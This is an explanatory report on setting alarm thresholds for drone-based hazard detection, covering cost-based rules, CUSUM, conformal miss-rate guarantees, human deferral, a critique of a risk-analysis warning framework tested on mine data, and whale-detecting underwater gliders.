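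If a miss does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A flagged segment has a 4.5% chance of being damaged, far above the threshold, so the drone should report all 209 even though more than nine in ten of the reports will be wrong. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, this policy causes 200 units through false alarms and an average of 250 through misses, because it misses half a damaged segment on average. Never warning would cause 5,000 units, and raising an alarm for every segment would cause 9,990. Reporting the flagged segments does less harm than never warning as long as a miss is more than about 21 times as harmful as a false alarm.

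This calculation assigns the same cost to the two-hundredth false alarm as to the first. In practice, operators may respond less readily when most alarms are false, so each further false alarm could do more harm. The calculation also assumes that somebody can follow up every alarm. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) proposes adjusting Elkan's threshold, which depends only on the costs, when resources are limited. If a vessel can visit only 50 of the 209 segments, the crew should visit the 50 with the highest probabilities, which amounts to using a higher threshold.

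### What a second look adds

Before the drone looks, the odds that a segment is damaged are 1 to 999. The software is 47.5 times as likely to flag a damaged segment as a sound one (95% divided by 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5. If the errors of a second look are independent of the first, a second flag multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, bringing them to about 2.26 to 1, a probability of 69%.

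| Result | Damaged segments | Sound segments | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any look | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| One look, negative | 0.5 | 9,790 | 0.005% |
| One look, positive | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Positive, then negative | 0.5 | 196 | 0.24% |
| Positive, then positive | 9.0 | 4 | 69% |

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the drone should raise the alarm after one positive look. Requiring two would cut the false alarms from 200 to 4, but it would raise the misses from 5% to almost 10% of damaged segments, and total harm would rise from 450 units to about 492. A segment flagged on the first look but clear on the second still has a 0.24% probability of damage, just above the 0.2% threshold for an alarm, so the drone should report it anyway. The second look would still help the crew decide which segments to visit first. If a miss were only 100 times as bad as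 a false alarm, the threshold would be about 1%, and a clear second look would justify cancelling the alarm.

The 69% figure holds only if the errors in the two pictures are independent, which is rarely true when the same camera takes both in the same water. Whatever made the first picture misleading is usually still there for the second. Marine growth with a crack-like edge still looks like a crack, the water is still murky, and the network applies the same weights to nearly the same pixels. Suppose half of the falsely flagged segments are flagged again, instead of the 2% expected if the errors were independent. The segments flagged twice would then include about 9 damaged ones alongside 100 sound ones, so the probability of damage would be about 8%.

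A hundred frames of the same shadow are little more evidence than one frame, but software that multiplies the odds for each frame will soon compute near-certainty from them. A second look from another angle, with sonar, or on another day is less likely to repeat the same error. Before multiplying the odds from both looks, engineers would have to measure how often the two are wrong together on segments whose condition they already know.

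### Evidence that builds up over time

Some hazards show up only as a slight change across a long series of readings. A threshold on single readings will miss the change or, if set low enough to catch it, will trigger constantly. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, instead adds up weak evidence across readings.

For each reading x, the program computes the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable x would be after the change than before it. It adds this to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

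S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + log[f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)])

Here f₀ describes readings before the change and f₁ readings after it. The drone raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen limit h. Without the reset, S would fall below zero during a long normal period, which would delay the alarm for a later leak.

For instance, a drone hovering over a valve might normally measure methane at 2.0 parts per million on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The operator wants to know if the average rises to 2.5. If the readings follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood ratio for a reading x is 2 × (x − 2.25). The drone adds each ratio to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative. Readings of 2.1, 1.8, 2.6, 2.4, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.8 give totals of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.0, 2.3, 3.2 and 4.3. If the alarm threshold h is 4, the drone raises the alarm on the seventh reading, although none of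 the readings was even two standard deviations above the normal average.

Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. In the methane example, the total climbs by 0.5 per reading on average after the leak starts, so it takes about 8 readings to reach a limit of 4 and about 20 to reach a limit of 10. The average time to a false alarm grows much faster. For independent readings it is at least e^h, which is about 55 readings for a limit of 4 and 22,000 for a limit of 10. At one reading a second, raising the limit from 4 to 10 delays a real alarm by about 12 seconds and raises the guaranteed minimum for the average time to a false alarm from under a minute to about six hours. Small changes take much longer to detect. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) uses as an illustration, adds only 0.005 per reading on average,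 so the total would take several hundred readings to reach a limit of 4.

No procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts that he therefore fixed the average time to a false alarm and compared procedures by their worst-case delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that CUSUM is optimal by that standard. In that paper's example, the data change at the 200th observation, and CUSUM, with a limit of 10, detects the change at the 212th.

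The optimality holds only if the engineers know f₀ and f₁ and the readings are independent. A gust that carries methane past the sensor for ten seconds can produce ten high readings with one cause, and false alarms then come sooner than e^h implies. The engineers must also choose h, which the mathematics does not determine. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), which covers cyber-attacks against physical systems, bases the best threshold on the damage expected while an attack goes undetected. For a leak, the equivalent is the damage from each further minute of escaping gas.

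### Guaranteeing a miss rate

Both the expected-cost rule and CUSUM rely on probabilities that engineers may not have. Conformal methods don't need these probabilities because they use only the order of the scores. The engineer instead chooses an acceptable miss rate, and the method finds a threshold that meets it.

The alarm threshold can be set by running the detector on pictures of n known cracks that it didn't train on and sorting the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 cracks and a target of 5%, k is 5. If the next crack is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. It falls below the threshold in at most 5 of those positions, so the probability of a miss is at most 5%. With 19 cracks, k is 1 and the threshold is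 the lowest score. With fewer than 19, k is 0 and the system can meet the target only by always raising the alarm.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their algorithm guarantees a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of unsafe examples and ε is a value engineers choose. With 50 examples, engineers who want a miss rate of at most 5% would set ε to about 3%. The group suggests that, in practice, about 30 unsafe examples are enough to meet a 5% target without too many false alarms.

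Tests of the method used recorded driving data, with warnings for cars about to come too close, and simulated attempts by a robot to pick up objects. On one driving dataset, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the bound and false alarms were well below 1%. On the harder grasping task, a 5% setting gave 5% misses and 11% false alarms, and a 10% setting gave 10% misses and 4% false alarms. When random numbers replaced the grasping score, the miss rate still met its bound, but the system gave false alarms in 90 to 95% of harmless cases. Because the guarantee on misses holds even for a useless detector, a buyer also needs to see the false-alarm rate.

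Sandireddy's fire detectors raised more false alarms when they were allowed to miss fewer fires. With a 5% miss target, the false alarm rate ranged from 1.2 to 3.0%, depending on the detector and on how it combined several suspected fires in one picture. With a 1% target, the rate ranged from 6.7 to 21.9%. In some pictures of distant fires or thin smoke, the detector found nothing and the score was zero, so no useful threshold would have caught those fires.

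#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of cracks the engineers might have collected, so the rate for the one set they have may be higher. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with a 10% target and 500 calibration cases, in which the true error rate still has a 48% chance of exceeding the target. With that many cases, the excess is usually small. With 19 cracks and the threshold at the lowest score, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%. Engineers can be more certain of staying under a limit if they choose a threshold that misses fewer calibration cases. By a formula that Hultberg and colleagues quote, a threshold that misses about 6.4% of 500 calibration cases will keep the true rate under 10% with 90% confidence. Their own method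 extends this kind of guarantee to a growing collection, so an operator could add newly confirmed cracks after each season and recompute the threshold.

The 5% target is also an average over kinds of hazard. Sandireddy's two detectors met it overall, but they missed between 8 and 9% of the pictures that showed only smoke and fewer of those with flames. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors were least reliable at giving early warnings. Calibrating a separate threshold for smoke would correct this, if there are enough smoke pictures.

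Misses can cluster as well. Luo and colleagues note that a driver who meets at most one dangerous situation has little reason to care whether failures cluster, whereas a company with a large fleet might see many failures at once. They found little sign of clustering in their driving data. A pipeline operator is more exposed, because poor visibility on a single day makes every crack on the route harder to detect. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that the drone misses every crack on one mission in twenty.

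Some conformal guarantees limit false alarms rather than misses. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, calibrates a robot's failure detector only on successful runs. This is much easier to do for a pipeline, since pictures of sound pipe are plentiful, but it does not limit how often the detector misses a defect. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for object detectors and finds that some cover only how accurately the boxes fit the objects detected.

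### When conditions change

The argument about equally likely positions requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the known cracks and the new one is equally probable. Twenty frames of a single crack don't satisfy this, because they resemble each other more than they resemble the next crack. Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each driving scene for this reason. Exchangeability also fails if the known cracks were filmed in clear, shallow water but the drone now works in deep, murky water.

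The threshold depends only on the hazardous cases in the calibration set, so the guarantee on the miss rate still holds if damage is rarer on the real pipeline, provided the damage looks the same. But precision will fall, meaning that a larger share of alarms will be false.

For other changes, the obvious remedy is to collect new examples. Luo and colleagues consider that affordable because about 50 unsafe cases are enough. It is affordable for cars, perhaps, but 50 confirmed cracks in murky water might take many years to find. More recent work tries to manage with less:

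- If engineers know how the mix has changed, for example that murky pictures are now twice as common, they can give the old cases different weights. Hultberg and colleagues prove a guarantee for this, but it requires the exact weights.
- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on unlabelled data from the new conditions, using labels that the model itself produces. On standard sets of small images this recovered some of the lost reliability, at the price of vaguer predictions. For an alarm, vaguer would mean more false alarms.
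- *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), from another field, proves that the guarantee weakens by at most ρ if the old and new data differ by no more than ρ in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. A 5% target with ρ of 0.1 becomes 15%. Somebody still has to find ρ.

Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the program changes its working error rate after every case whose outcome it learns. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the update as

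α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where α is the target, λ is a step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step of 0.01, one miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095 and each catch raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 catches to undo one miss. The long-run error rate approaches the target even if conditions shift.

But the program needs feedback about its misses, and a drone that fails to report a crack may not get it for years, if ever. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines whether late feedback is still informative about present conditions when it arrives. It may be for slow corrosion, but feedback about yesterday's visibility won't be. Automatic adjustment can also hide a problem. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a study of language models, a shift roughly quadrupled the miss rate of a fixed threshold, while the miss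 rate of an adaptive one barely moved. An operator who watched only the adaptive rate would have had little sign that anything had changed.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a threshold still works, without adjusting it. The monitor keeps a running score of the evidence that the miss rate has risen above its limit. The score starts at 1, rises after each miss and falls after each catch. With a 5% limit and one reasonable sensitivity setting, a miss multiplies the score by 2.9 and a catch multiplies it by 0.9. If the score reaches 10, the operator should stop trusting the threshold. Three misses among eleven confirmed cracks would be enough, and the chance that the monitor ever gives this signal while the miss rate is within its limit is at most 10%. This method also requires the true result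 for each case, which an operator could get by sending a cabled vehicle to re-inspect a random sample of segments, including ones where the drone raised no alarm.

None of these methods covers what the sensors never recorded. *SCORE* (2026), which studies drones flying through smoke or dust in enclosed spaces, limits its guarantee to obstacles within view and range. It describes this limit as inherent in the theorem and impossible to fix.

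### Handing over the uncertain cases

The software can pass an uncertain case to a person, to a larger model, or back to the drone for another look. In a 1970 paper, C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so. If any wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and handing over carries a penalty of c, the software should raise an alarm when the probability p that the danger is real is above 1 − c, stay silent when p is below c, and hand over everything between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the software decides by itself only when p is below 20% or above 80%. It doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%, because it raises an alarm in both cases.

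Unequal costs move both limits. If checking a case costs C_R and the check is always right, staying silent costs least when p is below C_R/C_M, and raising an immediate alarm costs least when p is above 1 − C_R/C_FA. In the pipeline example, if a check costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the limits are 0.02% and 90%, so all 209 flagged segments would go to a reviewer, as would a segment with two positive looks. If a check costs as much as a false alarm, the middle band disappears. The cost of a check includes the delay, which can be the largest part for a fire.

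Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives a case is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains, but a reviewer who receives the same murky picture will often be wrong. Learning to defer drops this assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system to account for the expert's errors as well as its own. In the simplest case, the system hands over a picture only if the expert is more likely to be right about it. If the software is right about 60% of murky pictures and the reviewer is right about 55%, handing them over increases errors, even though the software is unsure. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the comparison to experts whose reliability changes over time, so a reviewer near the end of a night shift would receive fewer cases, or different ones.

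Training a deferral rule requires a record of the reviewer's answers on pictures for which someone later established the correct answer. Such pictures are scarce for cracks, and calibration also requires them, so a deferral rule for pipelines will probably be based on few real cases for some time.

### Who supplies the costs

No amount of pipeline footage can show how costly a spill would be. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) states formally that the threshold can't be derived properly unless someone supplies a reasonable cost ratio. Its method sets the threshold by another criterion, then calculates which cost ratio would have justified it.

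The same calculation shows that choosing a conformal target implies a judgement about how much worse a missed fire is than a false alarm, though someone who picks a strict target because it sounds safe may not notice. When Sandireddy tightened the target for YOLOv8n from 5% to 1%, with an alarm for any sufficiently confident detection, misses fell by 3.9 percentage points and false alarms rose by 6.9. If one picture in 1,000 shows a fire, the stricter target is better only if a missed fire is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

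The pipeline company can estimate its own losses from vessel days, lost production and repairs. It also pays for the false alarms, while part of the harm from a miss falls on fishing crews, coastal towns and workers on the platform. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too high from their point of view. A regulator can correct for that by capping the miss rate or putting a price on spills, but then it has to value deaths and damaged seabed in the same units as vessel days, and reasonable people disagree about how to do that.

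People also disagree about what counts as a hazard. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a drone's flights and stop any that became unsafe, then built a warning system from the stopped flights. In simulated tests, 25 unsafe flights were enough to calibrate it. The user chooses the miss rate, but what counts as a miss depends on how cautious the observer is. An observer who stops a flight at the first wobble will produce a system that warns more readily than one who waits until a crash looks certain, even if both systems have the same guaranteed miss rate.

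The company and the regulator don't always have to agree on how much worse a missed crack is than a false alarm. Suppose the company thinks it is 50 times as bad and the regulator thinks 5,000. The company would then want an alarm when the chance of a crack is above about 2%, and the regulator when it is above about 0.02%. A segment flagged once has a 4.5% chance of a crack, so both want the drone to report it. They disagree about a segment flagged on the first look but not the second, which has a 0.24% chance, and about any others between the two thresholds. They could count those segments before negotiating to see how much the disagreement matters.

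## Can risk analysis separate real warnings from false ones?

A risk analysis of a pipeline records what could damage it, how likely each kind of damage is and how bad the result would be. The expected-cost rule requires roughly this information, and a detector can't get it from pictures alone. Spahic and colleagues therefore propose the Warning Identification Framework, which uses risk analysis to sort a detector's anomalies into real and false warnings. The idea is sound in principle, but their 2023 test used data from coal mining, and it gives stronger evidence that an unsupervised detector is not enough on its own than that the framework improves the results.

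### Two versions of the framework

Spahić and colleagues first described the framework in 2021 as a concept, without an experiment. Domain experts begin by identifying the risk. They use past records and their own knowledge to write down which events can lead to damage, how often those events occur and what would follow. They then rank the warning signals in the order they would appear as the problem develops. Finally, they plan how the drone should respond to each signal, a step called "orchestration of actions".

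The ranking has four stages, from the earliest sign the drone can sense to a recognised warning that requires action. On a pipeline, the stages might be discoloured coating, bare metal, visible pitting and escaping gas. The time between detecting an anomaly and recognising it as a warning is called the "anomaly response state", and the longer it lasts, the less time the operator has to act.

The 2023 version starts with "warning characterization", in which experts ask what can go wrong in a particular operation, given its goals, equipment, location and season. In "warning analysis", they work out how likely each hazard is and how it would appear in the data. In "warning prioritization", they rank hazards by impact, which determines whether the system should notify anyone.

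The 2021 ranking is based on time and the 2023 ranking on severity, so the two can conflict. For example, the first faint sign of a crack beside a crewed platform is an early-stage signal of a very severe hazard. A useful system would need both, because severity determines how much harm a missed alarm does and the stage determines how long a response can wait.

The later version also recommends a "Human In the Loop", but only as a backup if the system fails to operate autonomously. The person doesn't have to approve each alarm, so this is closer to a human on the loop.

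### What risk analysis adds to unlabelled data

An unlabelled picture contains nothing that links a dark patch to a leak, so engineers make that link through hazard identification. They use structured exercises such as a what-if checklist or a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant part by part and asks how each could deviate from its design. Spahic's later talk includes a list for pipelines: leaking fluid, external corrosion, dents and bends, nearby objects, debris that hides the pipe, and poor support from the seabed. Software can use such a list to rank a bent pipe above a drifting plastic bag even if both have the same anomaly score, but the list doesn't help it recognise the bend.

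Likelihood analysis supplies base rates. Engineers often use a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or an event tree, which works forwards from an initial failure. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a flag raised the probability of damage from 0.1% to 4.5%. If the risk analysis finds that damage is ten times as common where ships anchor (1%) and a tenth as common in a protected area where anchoring is banned (0.01%), the same flag would raise the probability to 32% in the anchorage and about 0.5% in the protected area. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the drone should report the flag in the anchorage but not the one in the protected area.

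Consequence analysis estimates how much harm a hazard would cause. For a leak, engineers calculate how much material would escape, which they call the source term, and then how it would spread. This gives them a basis for estimating the harm from a missed alarm, although Spahic and colleagues use the analysis only to rank hazards as low, medium or high impact.

The framework relies on historical data, but it is meant for rare, severe events, which have the fewest records. Experts will therefore often have to estimate the likelihood from judgement.

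### The test on mine data

Mining puts rock under stress, and a strong tremor can cause a rock burst, a sudden and violent failure of the rock that can kill miners. Spahic and colleagues used 2,584 records of seismic activity from coal mining, none collected by drones, each summarising an eight-hour shift. The reported collection period is two months, but that many consecutive shifts would take more than two years, so the period is probably wrong or the records come from several places at once.

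Three expert methods had already rated every shift as having no, low, medium or high hazard:

- The seismic method uses the energy of recorded tremors. At a coal face, a strongest tremor of up to 10,000 joules counts as no hazard, and one above 5 million joules counts as high.
- The seismoacoustic method uses changes in the activity and energy that geophones, which are sensors for ground vibration, pick up from the rock.
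- A variant of the seismoacoustic method uses only the most active geophone.

The group then ran isolation forest on the data and compared the 259 shifts it flagged as anomalies with each set of ratings. The last row of the table shows how many matches 259 randomly chosen shifts would produce on average.

| | Seismic | Seismoacoustic | Most active geophone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts rated hazardous | 902 | 1,004 | 242 |
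| Anomalies rated hazardous | 159 | 108 | 32 |
| Anomalies rated non-hazardous (noise) | 100 | 151 | 227 |
| Hazardous shifts not flagged | 743 | 896 | 210 |
| Low-impact shifts flagged | 166 of 902 | 104 of 956 | 29 of 212 |
| Medium-impact shifts flagged | none rated medium | 6 of 48 | 5 of 30 |
| Matches expected by chance | 90 | 101 | 24 |

None of the methods rated any shift as high hazard. The paper's counts by impact level add up to slightly more than the total number of matches (166 against 159 for the seismic method). The discrepancy is unexplained but too small to change the result.

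On average, the detector flagged about 14% of the low-impact hazards and 14.5% of the medium-impact ones. The group concludes that unsupervised detection can't reliably identify seismic hazards or rank them by severity, and that detection needs some form of supervision.

The detector matched the seismic ratings far more often than random flags would have, so it picked up something about tremor energy. It matched the seismoacoustic ratings hardly more often than chance. Of the medium-impact shifts, the detector caught 6 of the 48 and 5 of the 30, close to the 5 and 3 or so that random flags would have caught.

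The detection rates are also low partly because the program flagged so few shifts. It flagged 259 of 2,584, almost exactly a tenth, so it was probably set to flag the most isolated tenth of the data. Even a perfect detector with 259 flags could find only 29% of the 902 shifts that the seismic method rated hazardous. The paper reports results for only this setting.

### Does a match show that the warning was true?

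The 159 matches are true warnings only if the seismic ratings are right, and the expert methods often disagree. The seismic and seismoacoustic methods rated the same 393 shifts as hazardous and the same 1,071 as non-hazardous, so they agreed on 57% of shifts. If each method's ratings were shuffled randomly among the shifts, they would agree on about 53%. Both methods may still be useful, since they measure different things, but they will often differ on whether an anomaly is a true warning or noise.

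A detector can also match a rating because both use the same measurements. The seismic rating depends on tremor energy, which the detector can also use, so a shift with very strong tremors will tend to both receive a high rating and be flagged by the detector. The dataset's 19 attributes also include the three ratings. If the detector received those as inputs, some of its agreement with the ratings came from using them.

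A better test would be whether a strong tremor followed. The public dataset records whether a high-energy tremor occurred in the next shift, but Spahic and colleagues used the expert ratings as the truth instead. Anyone could score the detector and all three expert methods against that record. Until somebody does, the matches show that the detector agrees with an expert method, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

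A bigger problem with treating this as a test of the framework is that the filter would use the same seismic ratings that determine which alarms count as false. Keeping only the anomalies that the seismic method rated hazardous would remove all 100 false alarms by definition. It would not recover the 743 hazardous shifts that the detector missed, since a filter can only remove alarms. A mine that already has a rating for every shift could also base its alarms on the ratings, without the detector.

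A fair test would have experts write their hazard criteria in advance, apply them to anomalies in new data, and check what happened next. It would also compare the combined system with the criteria alone.

The likelihood step contributed little in the mine test. The paper gives a formula for conditional probability, but nearly all the reported figures are just the share of shifts at each hazard level, such as 65% with no hazard and 35% with low hazard under the seismic method. An average over all shifts can't distinguish one anomaly from another. The anchorage example works because the base rate differs between places, but the mine test had no comparable variation.

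The group gave high-impact hazards a probability of 0% because none appeared in the data, and it acknowledges this as a limitation. Even with no such event in 2,584 shifts, a standard statistical rule of thumb suggests that the true rate could still be about one in 860 shifts, if the shifts are independent. At three shifts a day, that is one severe event every nine or ten months. Software that treated the 0% as the true probability would dismiss every sign of the most dangerous tremors.

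### The drone studies

The NTNU work also includes two studies with drone data, though neither measured how well the framework separates true warnings from false ones. In *Manually or Autonomously Operated Drones*, Spahic (2022) examined whether data collected autonomously suit machine learning as well as data collected under a pilot's control. The task was to classify water flow from 20,187 samples of water-sensor measurements collected by both kinds of drone.

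Spahić's defence reports no significant difference between the two. If that holds more widely, companies could train software for autonomous drones on their archives from remotely operated vehicles. But the defence gives no accuracy figures, so a reader can't tell whether the methods did equally well or equally badly. The dataset was also highly imbalanced, and the defence mentions a high number of reported anomalies (10%) from the underrepresented class. A rare kind of water flow isn't necessarily dangerous, so this seems to be the same confusion of rarity with hazard as in the mine data.

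The other study used the 204,000 pipeline pictures from Equinor. Too few showed real damage to train a classifier, so Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen, with Kameshwar Poolla, added artificial damage to real pictures using guided image interpolation. They then trained a convolutional network to classify each picture as showing damage or not, and marked where the damage was. The defence presents this as a cheap way to create training data and to make the software's output easier to understand. It doesn't give a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

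In her later talk, Spahic lists several limitations. The network classifies only one kind of anomaly and misclassifies smaller damage. In one of her examples, it classified a damaged pipe as undamaged. Shrinking the pictures loses information, but keeping them large takes much more time and power. This loss may well explain some of the misses. If software shrinks a picture from 4,000 pixels across to 224, a crack 10 pixels wide ends up about half a pixel wide. Missing small damage is a serious weakness in an early warning system, because most damage starts small.

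A network trained on pictures of artificial damage may also learn to recognise traces of the editing, such as an unnaturally smooth edge. It would then do well on other edited pictures and badly on real cracks. Engineers can check for this only by testing the network on pictures of real damage that they kept out of the training set. Even a few dozen of these would be more informative than thousands of edited ones.

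Still, risk analysis may be more useful for choosing which damage to add to the training pictures than for filtering detections. Experts make that choice, so their knowledge can help the detector find damage it would otherwise miss, which a filter applied after detection can't do.

### Frequent, reappearing and expanding anomalies

A series of pictures might show whether a patch matters, which a single picture often can't. Spahić divides anomalies into three categories by how they change over time. The categories are conceptual, and she illustrates them in her defence but doesn't report a test.

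Marine growth is a frequent anomaly, but an operator can't safely ignore it because it may hide damage. The operator might clean a sample of overgrown sections, or send a drone with a sensor that can measure the steel underneath. Spahic and colleagues mention a related difficulty in their review of other methods, which is that new behaviour stops being anomalous if it persists. This is convenient when the change is a newly installed clamp on the pipe, but dangerous when it is a slow leak.

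Reappearing anomalies come and go, for example with seasonal changes in the sea, and may not require extra resources. This category needs the most caution because a seasonal anomaly can still be a real risk. Currents might wash the sand from under a pipe every winter and return it every summer, and the pipe would bend each time it lost support. Poor seabed support is one of the risk factors Spahic lists.

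To tell when an expanding anomaly, such as spreading corrosion, is approaching a hazardous state, the drone has to find the same spot on each mission and measure the patch accurately. If each measurement has a typical error of 3 millimetres, the difference between two measurements has a typical error of about 4.2 millimetres. A patch that grows by 2 millimetres a year would then take more than four years to grow by twice that error. Frequent missions would shorten the wait, since a trend across many measurements is easier to detect than a difference between two. On its first mission, the drone has no earlier pictures to compare, so it can't use any of the categories.

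Other sensors could supply some of the missing information. Spahic's *Context-based and image-based subsea pipeline degradation monitoring* proposes supplementing pictures with adaptive sensor scheduling and a model that takes context into account. An inspection company could, for example, schedule a sonar survey wherever growth hides the pipe. In their 2023 paper, Spahic and colleagues planned to interview pipeline specialists and test the framework on series of inspection pictures, which would be much closer to its intended use than the mine data.

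### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to the framework is that a list of known hazards can't rank unknown ones. Spahić and colleagues discuss this problem in their 2021 paper, using a classification by the risk researchers Flage and Aven that divides events into those known to the analysts, those known only to other people, those suspected on weak evidence, and those unknown to everyone. They suggest that unknown events are arguably the most dangerous, because people can act to prevent the others. Yet the framework's first step concentrates on known events that become apparent in new conditions.

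A hazard list used strictly as a filter could even make matters worse by discarding a correct warning about a new kind of damage because it matches nothing on the list. In a later talk, Spahic similarly criticizes fixed boundaries and if-then rules, saying they leave no space for novelties.

The detector in the 2023 paper runs without labels, so it can still flag things that the risk analysis missed. The framework is meant to distinguish uncertainties and novelties from both true and false alarms. Spahic and colleagues suggest future work on anomalies that match no known hazard, in case they indicate dangers that the expert methods don't yet cover.

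They don't provide a way to tell a novelty from noise, since both are anomalies that match nothing on the list. In the mine test, they treated the unmatched anomalies as insignificant. Some of the shifts with these anomalies may have come just before a strong tremor, which the dataset's outcome field could show.

Physics can help engineers detect some unlisted hazards, because they can recognise a dangerous effect without knowing its cause. If more gas enters a pipeline than leaves it, and changes in pressure and temperature don't account for the difference, gas is escaping somewhere. This would justify an alarm even if nobody had anticipated the failure that caused the leak. The method can't detect a crack that hasn't leaked yet, because the crack doesn't affect the gas balance.

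The 2023 paper discusses a broader proposal of this kind, by Eldevik and Pedersen (2018) of the risk-management company DNV GL, to combine data-driven models with causal and physical ones. Spahic's group objects that complex physical models can take days to run, and that engineers can't simulate every condition in advance. This objection is fair for a detailed simulation of a corroding pipe, but a gas balance takes almost no computing.

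Another option is to keep the unmatched anomalies for a person to review later. With the seismic ratings, 100 of the 2,584 shifts were flagged but unmatched, or about one every nine days at three shifts a day. If the same share of the 204,000 pipeline pictures were unmatched, a person could review all 7,900 or so in under four and a half hours, at two seconds each. The review would come too late for a fast leak, but experts could use it to add new kinds of damage to the list before the next mission.

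## How well have underwater drones warned at sea?

The best-tested warning system on an underwater drone detects whales. Software on board picks out possible calls, a person ashore checks them, and the authorities then ask or order ships to slow down. In the main published test, the system gave no false alarms but failed to detect whales on roughly a fifth of the days they called. There is far less public evidence on how well inspection drones and naval gliders warn.

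### From a whale call to an alarm

In *Slocum Gliders Provide Accurate Near Real-Time Estimates of Baleen Whale Presence*, Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues (2020) tested a common model of underwater glider, the Slocum, fitted with an underwater microphone (hydrophone) and a small processor. A glider is a drone with no propeller. A pump changes its volume so that it sinks and rises, and short wings turn part of that movement into forward travel. It covers only about 0.65 kilometres an hour, but it is quiet and can stay at sea for months.

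The processor samples the sound 2,000 times a second and computes a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It traces each continuous tone as a line, called a pitch track, compares the line's measurements with those of known calls in a library, and assigns the track to the type of call it most probably belongs to. The upcall of the North Atlantic right whale rises from about 100 to 300 hertz. A sei whale's call falls from 82 to 34 hertz, and a fin whale gives short pulses near 20 hertz. Humpbacks have no single identifying call, so a person has to recognise the pattern of their song.

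Every two hours the glider surfaces, fixes its position and sends pitch tracks ashore by satellite. An analyst examines them on a web page and scores each species in each 15-minute period as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected". After this human review, the results go to a public website and, by email and text message, to the people who need them.

### What the test found

Baumgartner's group ran one glider off Cape Cod for 112 days in 2015 and 118 days in 2016. After each recovery, an experienced analyst checked the stored audio by eye and ear, and the group treated this second review as correct. The review covered 5,421 periods of 15 minutes.

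| Species | Missed, by 15-minute period | Missed, by day | False share of detections, by 15-minute period | False share of detections, by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right whale | 47% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Humpback whale | 34% | 17% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Sei whale | 59% | 22% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Fin whale | 64% | 24% | 0.3% | 0% |

Only 4 of the 2,004 periods that the analyst scored as detections were wrong. The daily miss rates are lower than the others because one recognised call is enough to count the whole day as a detection. They are also more useful, since a single detection can slow ships for about two weeks.

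The right whale figures are based on few cases. The glider detected right whales on 23 of the 28 days with calls and gave no false alarms on the 110 days without calls. By the usual rule of thumb for events not yet observed, the true false alarm rate could be nearly 3% of days without calls. It is probably much lower, because the analyst made so few errors on the other species.

The miss rates probably understate how often whales were missed. The group left out periods for which less than 3.75 minutes of pitch tracks had reached the shore, which is when an analyst was most likely to miss something. It also analysed the "possibly detected" periods separately, and the audio confirmed a right whale in 21 of the 68 such periods for that species. If those 21 count as misses, because no firm alarm would have gone out, the miss rate by 15-minute period rises from 47% to about 60%. The audio also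 can't reveal a whale that was silent or out of range, so a miss rate of zero would not mean that the glider had found every whale.

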